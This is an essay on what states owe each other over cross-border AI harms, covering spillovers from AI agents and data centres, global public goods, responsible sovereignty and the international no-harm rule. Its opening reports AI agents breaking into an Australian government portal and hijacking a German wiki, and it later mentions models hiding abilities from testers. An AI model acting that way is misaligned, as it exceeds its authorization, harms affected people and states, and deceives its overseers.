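# What States Owe Each Other over Cross-Border AI Risks, and Who Gets a Say in Global AI Rules

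## What are cross-border AI spillovers, and which states are involved?

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government portal for health-insurance statistics and retrieved data that was not public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on computers and websites with little human direction. Nobody in Australia had any part in the decision to run this one. The breach was a spillover, an effect of activity in one state on people in another who had no part in the decision. Economists call such an effect an externality. Spillovers can be welcome, as when one country's medical research cures patients elsewhere, but the harmful ones cause most of the argument.

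Up to three states have a role in a case like this. The home state is the one with legal authority over the company that develops or operates the system. For OpenAI, that is the United States. The affected state is the one where the harm occurs, here Australia. The host state is the one where the data centre running the system is located. It need not have been the United States, because a company can run its models from any country where it owns or rents servers.

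Each role brings different powers. A home state can license a company, fine it or demand its records. A host state can inspect the building or refuse it electricity, though it may know very little about the software inside. The affected state often has the least power, despite having the strongest reason to act, because the company, its staff and its machines may all be abroad. A state can hold two of these roles at once.

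### Four kinds of spillover

Some spillovers, such as the Australian breach, come from AI systems that act without anyone's authorization. In another case, a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki; OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that an AI system failed to follow human intentions. No person chose the harmful act in such cases, so laws that punish intent are hard to apply. Most of the useful precautions (testing an agent, limiting what it can access, monitoring what it does) are up to the company, so its home state can regulate them.

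People also deliberately misuse AI systems to harm others. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported harms involving AI, lists a purportedly AI-enhanced phishing campaign that allegedly impersonated Australian government services in a large welfare scam. (Phishing means sending fraudulent messages to trick people into handing over money or personal details.) This scam counts as a spillover only if the scammers, or the company whose model they used, were outside Australia. The scheme of home, host and affected states leaves out the state where the wrongdoer is, which may be the only one able to make an arrest. Misuse is even harder to contain when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately, and no government can recall the copies.

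Data centres bring environmental burdens, most clearly illustrated by a case within the United States. Near the line between Texas and New Mexico, developers are building two very large data centres and plan a third, each with its own power plant. ProPublica's *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* puts their combined annual greenhouse gas emissions, at full build-out, above those of two million cars. Regulators have largely considered the projects separately, partly because they are in different US states, and officials in one state have little say over a site minutes away in the other. Congress could pass a climate law covering both states, but two countries in the same position have no equivalent legislature.

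Unlike emissions, the water shortages that data centres cause stay close to the site. In Hindustan Times' *The AI data centre paradox*, Fengqi You of Cornell University notes that people may use AI services across the world while the water and power burdens remain local. The host state is therefore also an affected state. In the opinion piece *No Data Centers in Anyone's Backyard*, Ramachandran and Sabhikhi (2026) argue that local opposition in the United States is pushing companies to build in poorer countries, where governments welcome them with favourable rules. It is debatable whether this is a spillover in the strict sense, because the host government took part in the decision and may have sought the investment, although the people who draw on the same reservoir often had no say.

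Data centres use enough water to matter between states as well as within them. According to Chatham House's *AI's environmental footprint is growing in developing and emerging economies* (2026), one in four data centres worldwide is in a water-stressed area. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres' water consumption could rise from 560 billion litres a year to 1,200 billion in 2030. A significant share of that water is used to generate electricity and some to make chips, so part of the water a data centre depends on may come from another country.

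Finally, one state's rules have effects in others. According to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*, Australia plans to make AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are both American, so an Australian law would change what companies in the United States must record and disclose. Other countries might benefit without passing laws of their own if the companies find it simpler to use one reporting procedure everywhere. Rules can also push a burden abroad. Refusing planning permission for a data centre in Virginia, for example, may protect an aquifer there but move the data centre to India.

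National rules that differ widely do damage of another sort. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, argues that this fragmentation leaves governments and companies less able to work from shared rules on attribution and responsibility when a harm does cross a border. (Tony Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.)

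These four kinds do not cover everything. One of Oweke's examples is cancer-detection software that was trained on data from high-income countries. It misdiagnoses patients across the Global South, whose skin tones and disease profiles were missing from that data. Nobody misused the software, and it did not exceed its authorization. It could count as an effect of rules if regulators in the home state had cleared it on evidence about their own population, but that would stretch the category. A scheme built around accidents and crimes will probably give too little attention to harm from ordinary, lawful use abroad.

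### Which parts of AI safety are global public goods

Preventing spillovers often means supplying what economists call a global public good, which benefits many countries at once. Such a good is non-rival, meaning that one country's use leaves no less for the others, and non-excludable, meaning that the supplier cannot easily withhold it from countries that did not contribute.

Inge Kaul, a former director of the UN Development Programme's Human Development Report Office, writes in *Global Public Goods* (2013) that peace and security have both properties. She calls a good with only one of them impure. For example, the atmosphere is open to everybody, but pollution degrades it. Patented drug knowledge does not wear out with use, but the patent holder can shut others out for a time. "Good" does not mean beneficial here, so a disease or a crime that may affect anyone anywhere belongs in the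 same category as a cure.

Shared safety research fits the definition well. Suppose a laboratory publishes a reliable way to test whether a model can break into computer systems. Any number of governments can use the method without using it up, and the laboratory can no longer keep it from anyone. Before publication, the method was closer to the patented drug, non-rival but excludable. Kaul stresses that publicness is usually a social or political choice, not an innate property, and safety research illustrates this because a company decides each time whether to publish. Protection from runaway agents also fits the definition. If developers keep their agents inside test environments, every connected network is safer, including those of states that contributed nothing.

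Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, is a private good, like wheat or office space. A chip that is busy with one company's job is not free for another's, and its owner can turn customers away. Governments that restrict chip sales tend to cite security, which is a public good, so it is easy to forget that compute is not a public good. It is then also easy to confuse the question of whether the restriction makes everyone safer with the question of who ends up with the chips.

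A trained model can be excludable or non-excludable, depending on how it is released. A company that offers its model only as a paid online service can choose who uses it. Once the company publishes the weights, the model is both non-rival and non-excludable, and so are the harms people can do with it.

Anyone who wants more of these goods faces two difficulties. The first is free-riding. Kaul (2014), in *Global Public Goods, Commons and Governance*, observes that states, much like private actors within a country, wait for someone else to supply a global public good and then enjoy it without contributing. A national government can counter free-riding with taxes, but no world government exists to levy them. The second difficulty is that a good can reach everyone without pleasing everyone. Human rights norms are global and bitterly contested, and a common AI safety standard could easily be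 contested too, particularly if it assumes laboratories and budgets that most countries lack.

### The sum, the weakest link and the best effort

How much cooperation a public good needs depends on how states' efforts combine. Suppose three states contribute efforts of 5, 3 and 0. The world gets 8 if the efforts add up, 0 if the smallest effort determines the result, and 5 if only the largest counts. In general, if state i contributes effort xᵢ, the amount supplied is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the xᵢ.

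According to Kaul, global public goods typically emerge through a summation process, in which many or all countries take policy measures at home and international agreements set the direction. AI incident reporting is an example. Each country that requires companies to disclose what their AI agents have done adds to shared knowledge about how such systems fail. If a country doesn't take part, that knowledge has a gap, but the rest is still useful.

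The containment of dangerous models depends on the state with the weakest controls. If nine states forbid the release of weights that would let an amateur run serious cyberattacks, and a tenth allows it, the weights are available in all ten. At present, few countries have companies able to build the most capable models, so containment depends on only those few. More countries will be involved if the cost of building such models falls.

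A single best effort can be enough for a scientific discovery. For example, once one team finds a technique that reveals when a model is hiding its abilities from its testers, a second discovery of it adds little. A rich state or company can supply such a good alone, and may find it worthwhile even if everyone else free-rides.

If the one of the three states that contributed nothing raises its effort to 1, the sum rises from 8 to 9 and the minimum from 0 to 1, while the maximum stays at 5. Persuading a reluctant state to contribute therefore helps a great deal when the outcome depends on the weakest link, somewhat when it depends on the sum of efforts, and not at all when it depends on the best effort. The strength of the argument for including every state varies in the same way. Most real cases mix the types. The technique for catching a deceptive model, for example, needs to be discovered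 just once, but it protects people only if companies in many countries use it.

### Technical standards and compute rules

A technical standard is a published specification of how to build, test or manage a system. A standard for AI agents might list the actions a developer has to log, define what counts as an incident, and set how many hours the developer has to tell the owner of an affected website. Companies follow a standard voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. When a law does, the standard's drafters have in effect written part of that law. The absence of a standard also has effects. After the wiki episode, according to Fortune, OpenAI argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing incidents in which its models behave in unintended ways.

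A compute rule is a law or regulation that governs AI through processing power. One type controls who may obtain advanced chips, for instance by requiring a licence to export them to certain countries. Another sets requirements based on how much computation a model's training uses. For example, a government might require safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication). Regulators like compute because they can count it. Chips are physical objects that can be traced to a buyer and a location, whereas a model's abilities are hard to measure and may not be apparent until after training. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

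A few places write standards and compute rules that affect many others, much as AI itself is, in Oweke's words, "developed by a few but deployed to many".

### Two claims to test

Responsible sovereignty is the norm that a state must take account of how its policies, and activities under its control, affect other states. One claim is that this norm gives states duties over AI spillovers that they can carry out in practice. Kaul wants states to accept responsibility for managing the spillovers they cause. Whether they can is a separate question when the spillover comes from a private company's software that runs in a second country and does damage in a third.

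The other claim is that states will cooperate on global public goods only if they negotiate the terms fairly. Kaul called fair and just negotiations "key prerequisites" for reaching international agreements and carrying them out. An arrangement that a few powers dictated but most states still followed for decades would be evidence against this claim. The claim looks least plausible for best-effort goods, which one state can supply without anyone's consent. Compute rules, technical standards and the hosting of data centres offer a test of both claims, because in each a small number of governments and companies can set terms that people in many other countries have to live with.

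## What does responsible sovereignty ask of a state?

Sovereignty traditionally means that a state governs its own territory and other states keep out of its internal affairs. Writers often trace the principle to the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. Under a strict reading, a government owes nobody abroad an explanation for what it does at home. Responsible sovereignty keeps the state's authority but adds duties to it. The idea has changed a good deal since the 1990s, mainly in whom the duties protect.

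### From a state's own people to other states

Francis Deng, a former minister of state and foreign affairs of Sudan, and four co-authors developed an early version of responsible sovereignty in *Sovereignty as Responsibility* (Deng, Kimaro and colleagues, 1996). They were concerned with civil wars in Africa, where governments had often left the victims without help. They argued that sovereignty makes a government responsible for its people's welfare and accountable for its performance at home and abroad, and does not shield it from interference. In 2005 the UN General Assembly endorsed a similar political commitment, the "responsibility to protect" populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

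In *Power and Responsibility* (2009), Jones, Pascual and Stedman kept the state's duties to its citizens and added duties to other states. *A Plan for Action*, published in September 2008 by Managing Global Insecurity, their project to advise the next US president on international security, had already stated the principle that "states must take responsibility for the external effects of their domestic actions". The three also thought powerful states have an interest in giving weaker ones the means to meet these duties, which they called a "responsibility to build".

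In an article for The Broker, a development policy magazine, Inge Kaul wrote that responsible sovereignty means a state must not let spillovers from its jurisdiction unduly harm other nations, but only as far as it can reasonably be expected to "internalize" them (bear the costs itself or stop causing them). She later preferred the name "mutually respectful sovereignty". Kaul (2022), in *Devising a fitting approach to GPGs*, recast it as a bargain. Every party should regard international agreements as the best available way to serve its national interests. In return, each state should make every effort to respect other states' interests and agreed global goals when it uses its own powers.

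Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, called his version "sovereign obligation". His Gulf News article *Time to unveil World Order 2.0*, adapted from a 2017 book, covers the fields where he thought states should have obligations to one another, including terrorism, nuclear proliferation, climate, cyberspace, health and trade. He gave infectious disease as an example of a field where the idea is already advanced. Countries are responsible for trying to detect outbreaks, responding to them and telling the rest of the world.

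Eyal Benvenisti, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, offers the most philosophical version. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he compares the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts, and sovereignty today to owning a small apartment in a high-rise with two hundred families, where nobody can move out. He concludes that a government is a trustee for humanity as well as for its own citizens. His summary for Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013) lists three minimal obligations. A state must take foreigners' interests into account when it makes policy, give a voice to everyone its policies affect, and accommodate foreign interests where it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe, it may even have to accept some loss.

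The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti argues in *Trustees of Humanity* (2026) that the opinion supports his theory in several respects. The opinion gives the theory some support, but the court used the phrase when discussing fairness between generations, and a duty to people not yet born doesn't automatically extend to people now living in another country.

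### The sovereignty paradox

Why would a government that values its independence accept any of this? Kaul's answer is that refusing costs it the very thing it wants to protect. In a press release from the Hertie School (2013), the Berlin university where she taught, she says that governments lose control over their own policy because they defend it in the old way, by avoiding cooperation. She calls this the sovereignty paradox, and it works in four steps:

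1. A government sees international cooperation as a loss of freedom to set its own policy, so it stays out. Kaul finds this understandable, since cooperation has largely been a "power play".
2. The problem is one that no state can solve alone, so it stays unsolved.
3. It grows into a crisis, such as a financial crash, an epidemic or a catastrophic flood.
4. The crisis dictates what the government must do and spend. The government ends up with less freedom than it would have had if it had cooperated.

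This is plausible as a claim about all states together. But governments decide one at a time, so the argument depends on a premise that Kaul does not prove: that a state will lose more freedom by its own refusal than by joining.

An invented example shows where this can fail. Suppose that a state gives up 6 units of freedom by joining an agreement, which lowers the chance of a crisis from 30% to 10%. If the state would lose 50 units in a crisis, joining reduces its average loss by 10 units (20% of 50), so it should join. A stronger state that would lose only 20 units reduces its average loss by just 4 and does better to stay out. In general, a state gains from joining only if (p − q) × L > c, where p is the chance of a crisis if it stays out, q is the chance if it joins, L is what it would lose in a crisis, and c is what it gives up by joining.

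A small state can instead fail the test because its membership barely changes the risk. The crisis might do it 100 units of harm, but if joining lowers the risk only from 30% to 29%, its expected harm falls by just one unit. This is ordinary free-riding, and an agreement that takes effect only when many small states join can overcome it, because their joint decision changes the risk substantially. Such an agreement doesn't solve the problem of the strong state, which fails the test because it can absorb the crisis, and strong states are often the ones whose cooperation matters most.

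Kaul has a partial reply. She cites studies finding that prolonged inaction on a global problem often costs far more than prompt action, even for individual countries. She also says that the countries which gain most from an agreement can give the others money or technology, so that everyone has a reason to join. This could persuade a strong state to take part, but the most exposed countries might then be paying the country that causes the harm. The better reply is probably that no state can absorb every crisis. The United States can withstand a few embarrassing break-ins by AI agents, but it might have more trouble with an epidemic that someone started with the help of an AI system.

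The paradox also covers only problems that come back to hurt the state that neglected them, and many spillovers don't. When an OpenAI agent took unpublished data from an Australian government portal, the harm fell on Australia, and the United States lost little of its freedom to make policy. A duty covering one-way harm like this needs another basis. Kaul supplies one when she compares sovereignty to personal freedom, which people can enjoy securely only if they respect the freedom of others. This argument from reciprocity is a good one, but it has less force for a state that has little to fear from the other side.

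### Is a state that refuses always a free-rider?

In *The international financial architecture as a global public good*, Andreas Follesdal (2022) of the University of Oslo questions an assumption behind much discussion of global public goods, that every state wants the good and any state that holds back is shirking. His example is investment treaties and the tribunals that decide disputes under them. Whether these treaties increase investment is an open question, and the evidence that such investment helps poor countries develop is unclear. He calls the arrangements club goods, which benefit their members, and says they may harm outsiders. If so, a government that objects to them isn't free-riding.

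More generally, he objects that calling something a "public good" hides disagreement over how its benefits are divided. Suppose two safety agreements would each leave two countries better off than no agreement, but one gives most of the gain to the first country and the other gives most of it to the second. The countries may fail to agree on either. Someone who sees this as free-riding will recommend sanctions or shaming, which do nothing to settle who gets what. The countries need terms they can both accept. Follesdal also argues that a fairer arrangement may leave some of today's winners worse off, so requiring that reform harm nobody would protect the existing unfairness.

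This criticism limits what one can infer from a state's refusal to cooperate. A country that rejects an AI testing standard may be shirking, or it may have good reason to object to the terms. But the criticism does not refute Kaul, who holds that cooperation must be fair to be effective. Follesdal himself cites a warning by her and two co-authors that apparent free-riding may have other causes, such as a lack of capacity.

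### To whom, why, and who judges?

Haass argues that governments owe these duties to other governments. Kaul adds duties toward agreed global goals, and Benvenisti argues that a state must also answer to individuals in other countries. The difference matters when a government welcomes a foreign company's data centre that takes water from local villagers. If the company's home state owes a duty only to the host government, that government's consent may be enough to satisfy it. Under Benvenisti's view, the villagers still have a claim to be heard.

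These writers also disagree about why a state should comply. Jones and his co-authors describe their case as a "realist call to action", not an appeal to the common good, and Haass says that his is born of "realism, not idealism". *Paradigm Lost* (2017), a review in Providence, objects that self-discipline is a moral struggle for nations as well as individuals, and that Haass's realism misses this. Benvenisti's *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2011) instead rests the duties on morality, and says that they hold even without a treaty and whether or not other states reciprocate.

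A duty based on self-interest ends when the interest does, which is the problem with the strong state discussed above. A moral duty remains even then, though a government may ignore it. Benvenisti's moral duty also demands less of states in one respect. It generally requires a state to accommodate foreigners only when the state loses nothing by doing so, whereas Kaul suggests that states might have to contribute a fair share of money and other resources to joint efforts.

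No proposal offers a convincing judge of whether a state has met its responsibilities. Haass wants the principal powers to agree on what counts as legitimate, according to Air University's review of his book *A World in Disarray*. That would let the states most able to cause harm define legitimacy. Kaul wants international monitoring and a council of independent, eminent people at the UN, but the council could only advise. Benvenisti applies his obligations to all branches of government, including courts. This at least points to existing judges whom governments usually obey, although they belong to the state whose conduct is in question.

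### Four objections

If sovereignty depends on good conduct, a powerful state may declare that another has forfeited its sovereignty, and invade. For centuries, empires justified conquest by claiming to manage the earth's resources for all humankind. Governments remain wary. As Benvenisti notes, some told a UN commission on international law that they opposed even a legal duty to seek outside help after a disaster too large for them to handle. In *Defining Down Sovereignty*, Etzioni (2016) accepts that armed intervention is sometimes justified but wants states to agree in advance which failures justify it and who decides whether they have occurred.

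Kaul replies that her version of responsible sovereignty fits the UN Charter's principle of non-interference better than current practice does, because an avoidable harmful spillover is itself a kind of interference. That argument works less well for Haass's version, because he wants governments to discuss military action against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The danger therefore comes from the remedy states attach to a duty. A duty to report AI incidents, for example, could carry only a financial penalty.

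The second complaint is that the norm is too vague for anyone to breach. Kaul's tests depend on words such as "unduly", "reasonably" and "avoidable". If a company tests an agent for two weeks and the agent still breaks into a foreign hospital's computers, we can't tell from these words whether the home state did enough. Vetterlein and Hansen-Magnusson, in *The Rise of Responsibility in World Politics*, offer a defence of sorts, on which some vagueness is deliberate. They distinguish accountability, which means looking back at the breach of a fixed rule and assigning blame, from responsibility, which means looking forward and leaving room to discuss who can do what.

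It is a fair description, but an affected state wants accountability. The better reply is that states can make the norm precise one field at a time, as they have with reporting disease outbreaks. Jones and his co-authors say that international order requires, among other things, negotiated understandings for each threat. AI has few of these so far, though the no-harm rule in customary international law may fill part of the gap. Haass expects the general process to take decades.

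Poor states may be unable to carry out these duties. A country with a handful of AI specialists cannot audit the models running in a foreign company's data centre. Kaul would apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibility, familiar from climate negotiations, under which all states share a duty but those with greater means do more. The "responsibility to build" goes further, because it has rich states pay for the missing capacity. It is doubtful that they will. Kaul reports that governments often take money from their aid budgets to pay for global public goods, which leaves both underfunded. Lack of capacity is a more serious objection to the duties of host states than to those of home states, since most of the leading AI companies are in rich or powerful countries.

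Finally, powerful states exempt themselves. Jones and his co-authors, who wanted the United States to lead, wrote that it had made itself sheriff and judge of the international system and had at times neglected the rules. Haass conceded that the first Trump administration's "America first" doctrine was largely inconsistent with his proposal. Anna Nadibaidze, in a blog for the Russian International Affairs Council, thought Russia was unlikely to support sovereign obligation unless the United States engaged with it on equal terms. *Sovereignty as irresponsibility*, a realist critique of the responsibility to protect, explains the pattern by distinguishing sovereignty in law, to which lawyers can attach duties, from sovereignty in fact, which is the power to decide. A state with enough of that power decides which duties apply.

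One answer to the objection that strong states will ignore these duties is that trade agreements bind them to reciprocal obligations, and the World Trade Organization arbitrates when a party complains. However, Follesdal warns that powerful states can veto such a mechanism, leave it or close it down. Benvenisti's point that one state's misconduct doesn't release the others shows that the duty survives, but it gives a strong state no new reason to perform it. The objection seems to me true of some states in some periods, but it doesn't show that the duties are mistaken or that less powerful states will ignore them too.

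### Six candidate duties

Together, these texts suggest six duties that a state might owe over spillovers, though none gives a complete list. Some of these duties have much firmer support than others.

- Foresee: find out, before approving or tolerating an activity, whom it could harm abroad. Benvenisti's duty to weigh foreigners' interests presupposes this, as does Kaul's suggestion that states consider regional and global effects when they make national policy.
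- Prevent: take reasonable steps to stop significant harm that the state can avoid. This is the core of Kaul's version, and the word "reasonable" carries most of the difficulty.
- Notify: warn other states promptly when something has gone wrong or is about to. Haass's example of disease outbreaks is the model, and this duty is probably the easiest to check.
- Consult: hear the people or governments that a decision will affect while it is still possible to change it. Benvenisti asks for this most clearly. A right to be heard is not a veto.
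- Cooperate: negotiate common rules in good faith, contribute a fair share, accept monitoring, and help weaker states to do their part. Follesdal's criticism implies that a state can reject a particular agreement without breaching this duty.
- Repair: stop the harm and compensate those who suffered it. The support here is thin. Kaul raises compensation for loss and damage as a question for states to work out, and Benvenisti's three minimal obligations do not include it.

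## Does international law already oblige states to prevent AI harm abroad?

Most of the duties listed above are proposals from scholars and former officials, which governments are free to ignore. But the no-harm rule is already law, and it requires a state to try to prevent significant harm to other states from activities under its jurisdiction or control. The rule is part of customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Customary law can bind states that haven't signed a treaty, which matters because no worldwide treaty covers cross-border harm from AI.

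The rule almost certainly covers an AI system that causes serious physical damage in another country. It is much less clear whether the rule covers a break-in that only copies data, and governments disagree about this.

### From smelter smoke to climate change

Smoke from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. The landowners and the company could not settle, so Canada and the United States went to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that a state must protect other states against "injurious acts by individuals from within their jurisdiction". Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, trace the no-harm rule back at least to this award.

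A private company ran the smelter. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that codifies international law, recounts that the tribunal still gave Canada the duty to bring the company's conduct into line with international law, and required the smelter to stop causing damage through fumes in Washington. The rule therefore applies to a government even when a private company does the damage, as is usually the case with AI.

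The Corfu Channel case concerned a danger that a state had merely tolerated. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the minefield, and it had warned nobody. The court said that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". It based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity".

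In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorized two mills on the river between them without first informing their joint river commission, as a 1975 treaty required. Argentina also claimed that the one mill in operation was polluting the water. In 2010 the court agreed with the first complaint and rejected the second for lack of proof, so the mill stayed open. A state can thus break its procedural duties even if no one proves damage. The judges described prevention as a customary rule that grew out of the due diligence a state owes on its own territory, and held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border.

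The court's advisory opinion of July 2025 on climate change applied the duty of prevention to greenhouse gases, a harm to which every state contributes. It called for a stringent standard of due diligence and set out what to look at in judging a state's conduct:

- whether the state has adopted appropriate measures, including rules for private companies
- what scientific and technological information was available
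- what international rules and standards apply
- what the state is capable of
- whether it took precautions where the science was uncertain
- whether it assessed the risk, and notified and consulted other states.

The court considers that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters. The list would serve well as a test for AI if "emitters" were changed to "developers", but the judges were discussing the environment and did not extend it to software. An advisory opinion is also not binding in itself.

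Judges heard the three earlier disputes only because they found that both governments in each had accepted their jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Australia could not sue the United States there over a rogue AI agent unless the United States agreed or a treaty between them gave the Court jurisdiction. The no-harm rule would still bind the United States, but Australia would mostly have to argue its case through diplomacy.

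### The 2001 articles, step by step

The most detailed version of the rule is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The General Assembly only "took note" of the articles, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023), an introduction for the UN by Sreenivasa Rao Pemmaraju, who steered them through the commission. The commission's official record, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The articles therefore bind states only where they restate customary international law. According to Coco and de Souza Dias, Article 3 restates custom in requiring states to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm or at least minimize the risk. The articles' procedural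 details probably do not all restate custom.

The articles place these duties on the "state of origin", meaning the state where someone plans or carries out the activity. For a model running in a foreign data centre, that is clearly the host state, because the commission gives priority to territory when jurisdictions compete. Because the definition includes the word "plans", the company's home state may also be a state of origin if the company decided there what the system would do. Where several states have jurisdiction, each must comply.

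The definition of risk ranges from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disastrous harm. The International Law Commission explains that risk depends on the combined effect of probability and magnitude. An AI system with an even chance of cutting off a foreign town's water for a week would probably qualify, as would an AI controller with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a meltdown at a nuclear power station. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the week without water would probably not qualify, because the commission excludes very low probabilities of merely significant harm. (These figures are invented, and the commission gives none.) "Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious, and it must be measurable by objective standards.

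Risk depends on what a properly informed observer would have seen, so a company's sincere confidence in its agent is no defence. However, the occurrence of harm does not prove that there was a risk beforehand. An activity can also become risky later. The commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. An AI model could similarly come to count as risky if researchers discovered, a year after its release, that it could break into industrial control systems.

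Once an activity falls within the articles, the state of origin has four main procedural duties:

1. Authorization: nobody may carry on the activity without the state's prior permission. This applies to major changes and to activities already under way. If an operator breaks the conditions, the state may have to withdraw permission.
2. Assessment: before deciding, the state must have an assessment of the possible harm to people, property and the environment abroad. The operator can write it, but a public or private authority must evaluate it, and the state answers for that authority's conclusions.
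3. Notification: if the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must send it, with the technical information behind it, to the states likely to be affected. It must then wait up to six months for their reply before authorizing anything.
4. Consultation: any state concerned can ask for talks on preventive measures. The state of origin must negotiate in good faith and take the others' interests into account, but they have no veto.

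A six-month wait is more practical for a dam than for an AI model, which its developer may have replaced by then. It is also harder to decide which states to notify, because an AI agent with internet access could harm people in almost any country, whereas a smelter has identifiable neighbours. Sending the same file to some 190 governments would make little sense, and a public register of risk assessments would probably work better.

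Article 14 lets a state withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property, though it must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much as it can. For AI, this exception could cover much of what states would otherwise have to share, because companies treat their training methods as trade secrets and governments increasingly treat the cyber abilities of the best models as a security matter. A reasonable reading would let a state withhold details of how a model works but still require it to share what the model might do to others. For example, Australia could have protected its portal better if it had known that an agent tended to look for ways around access controls, even without seeing the agent's code.

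### Which AI activities have "physical consequences"?

The 2001 articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The commission wanted to keep the subject manageable and to exclude harm from economic or monetary policy. The harm must follow from the nature of the activity itself, through natural laws, and not from an intervening policy decision. For instance, the articles cover a stockpile of weapons because it might explode by accident, but not because a government might use the weapons in a war.

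The table applies this test to several AI activities. The commission did not consider any of them, so the last column is a judgement.

| Activity | Link to harm abroad | Within the articles? |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre takes cooling water from a river that two states share | Less water flows downstream | Yes, if the loss is significant |
| An AI system controls a chemical plant near a border | A malfunction could release toxic gas | Yes |
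| An agent disables equipment in a foreign hospital | Patients suffer, but through commands sent over a network | Arguable |
| An agent copies unpublished government data | Confidentiality is lost, but nothing breaks | Probably not |
| A developer publishes model weights that criminals later use | The criminals' decision comes in between | Probably not |
| A government restricts chip exports | The loss is economic | No |

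The hospital is the hardest case. Computers and ventilators are physical machines, and bodily injury is physical harm, though one could object that software commands carry information and that the damage does not follow from a natural law as an explosion does. If the agent acted without authorization, no human policy decision came between the activity and the injury. In this respect, a runaway agent is more like an accidental explosion than the use of weapons in war. The articles may therefore fit misalignment better than misuse, if the harm is physical.

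This limit excludes much of what worries governments about AI, including data theft and disinformation. Customary law may still cover these harms, because the commission set the limit for practical reasons. Whether the underlying rule goes further depends on what states do and accept as law.

### How much diligence is due?

A state complies with the no-harm rule if it exercises due diligence, even when its efforts fail. States have disagreed about how much diligence is enough since at least the American Civil War, when Britain, a neutral, let a shipyard build the *Alabama*, which later attacked the Union's merchant ships. In the arbitration that followed, Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal disagreed and criticized Britain for overlooking a neutral's obligation "to amend its laws when they were insufficient", as the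 International Law Commission recounts. By the same logic, a home state today could not defend itself by saying that it had never passed a law on AI agents.

Governments sometimes accept that they have a duty to prevent harm abroad. After a 1986 accident at the Swiss chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry adequately.

Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, divides the standard into two steps. The first sets a minimum, which is whatever any reasonable state would have done in the circumstances. The second adjusts the requirement to the particular state and the particular danger, using six factors:

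- Knowledge. A state has to act on risks it knew about and on those it should have known about. Once one company's agent has broken into a foreign government's website, the home state can hardly call the next break-in unforeseeable.
- Capacity. This includes money, staff, technology and logistics. A state with a specialist institute for testing AI models can do more than one without.
- Control. A state usually has more control over what happens on its territory than over its nationals abroad. With AI, control may be split, since the host state can enter the data centre while the home state has authority over the engineers who can change the model.
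- Probability of harm. The likelier the harm, the more care the state owes.
- Severity. A state owes more care where people might die than where they might lose access to a website.
- Vulnerability. People who are particularly exposed to a danger, or less able to protect themselves, are entitled to more protection.

These factors can conflict. A poor host state may have full legal control over a building and almost no capacity to understand what runs inside it. Besson offers no formula for such cases, so a judge would have to weigh the factors. She argues that the standard is still determinate because legal reasoning can reach a definite answer in each case. Her argument is more convincing for fields with active courts than for AI, where no international court has yet decided a case of this kind.

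Kaul would apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to poor states' duties. Principle 7 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development gives two reasons for expecting more of developed countries: their resources and the pressure they put on the global environment. Besson sees the variability of due diligence as an expression of the same idea. The International Law Commission takes a state's economic level into account, but holds that it never removes the obligation and that every government must show at least "a minimal degree of vigilance".

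For AI, the two reasons behind the principle mostly apply to the same countries, since those with the leading developers have the most expertise and produce the most risk. General wealth is a poor guide to which countries these are. China, for example, counts itself as a developing country but has some of the world's leading AI companies. A tribunal should therefore consider what a state can do about AI rather than its wealth per head. It might expect the United States or China to test the most capable models before release, but expect a small host state only to keep a register of large data centres and require operators to report incidents.

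Developing countries disputed a similar point while the commission was drafting its articles. In 1989 Julio Barbosa, then in charge of the project, proposed that a state should have duties only if it knew, or had the means of knowing, that a hazardous activity was going on. Pemmaraju reports that Barbosa later proposed presuming that the state knew unless there was evidence to the contrary. Many developing countries objected, with the gas disaster at Bhopal in India in mind. The plant there belonged to a multinational with headquarters in the United States, and the host state had little means of finding out about the danger. A government that hosts a foreign company's AI data centre has much the same difficulty.

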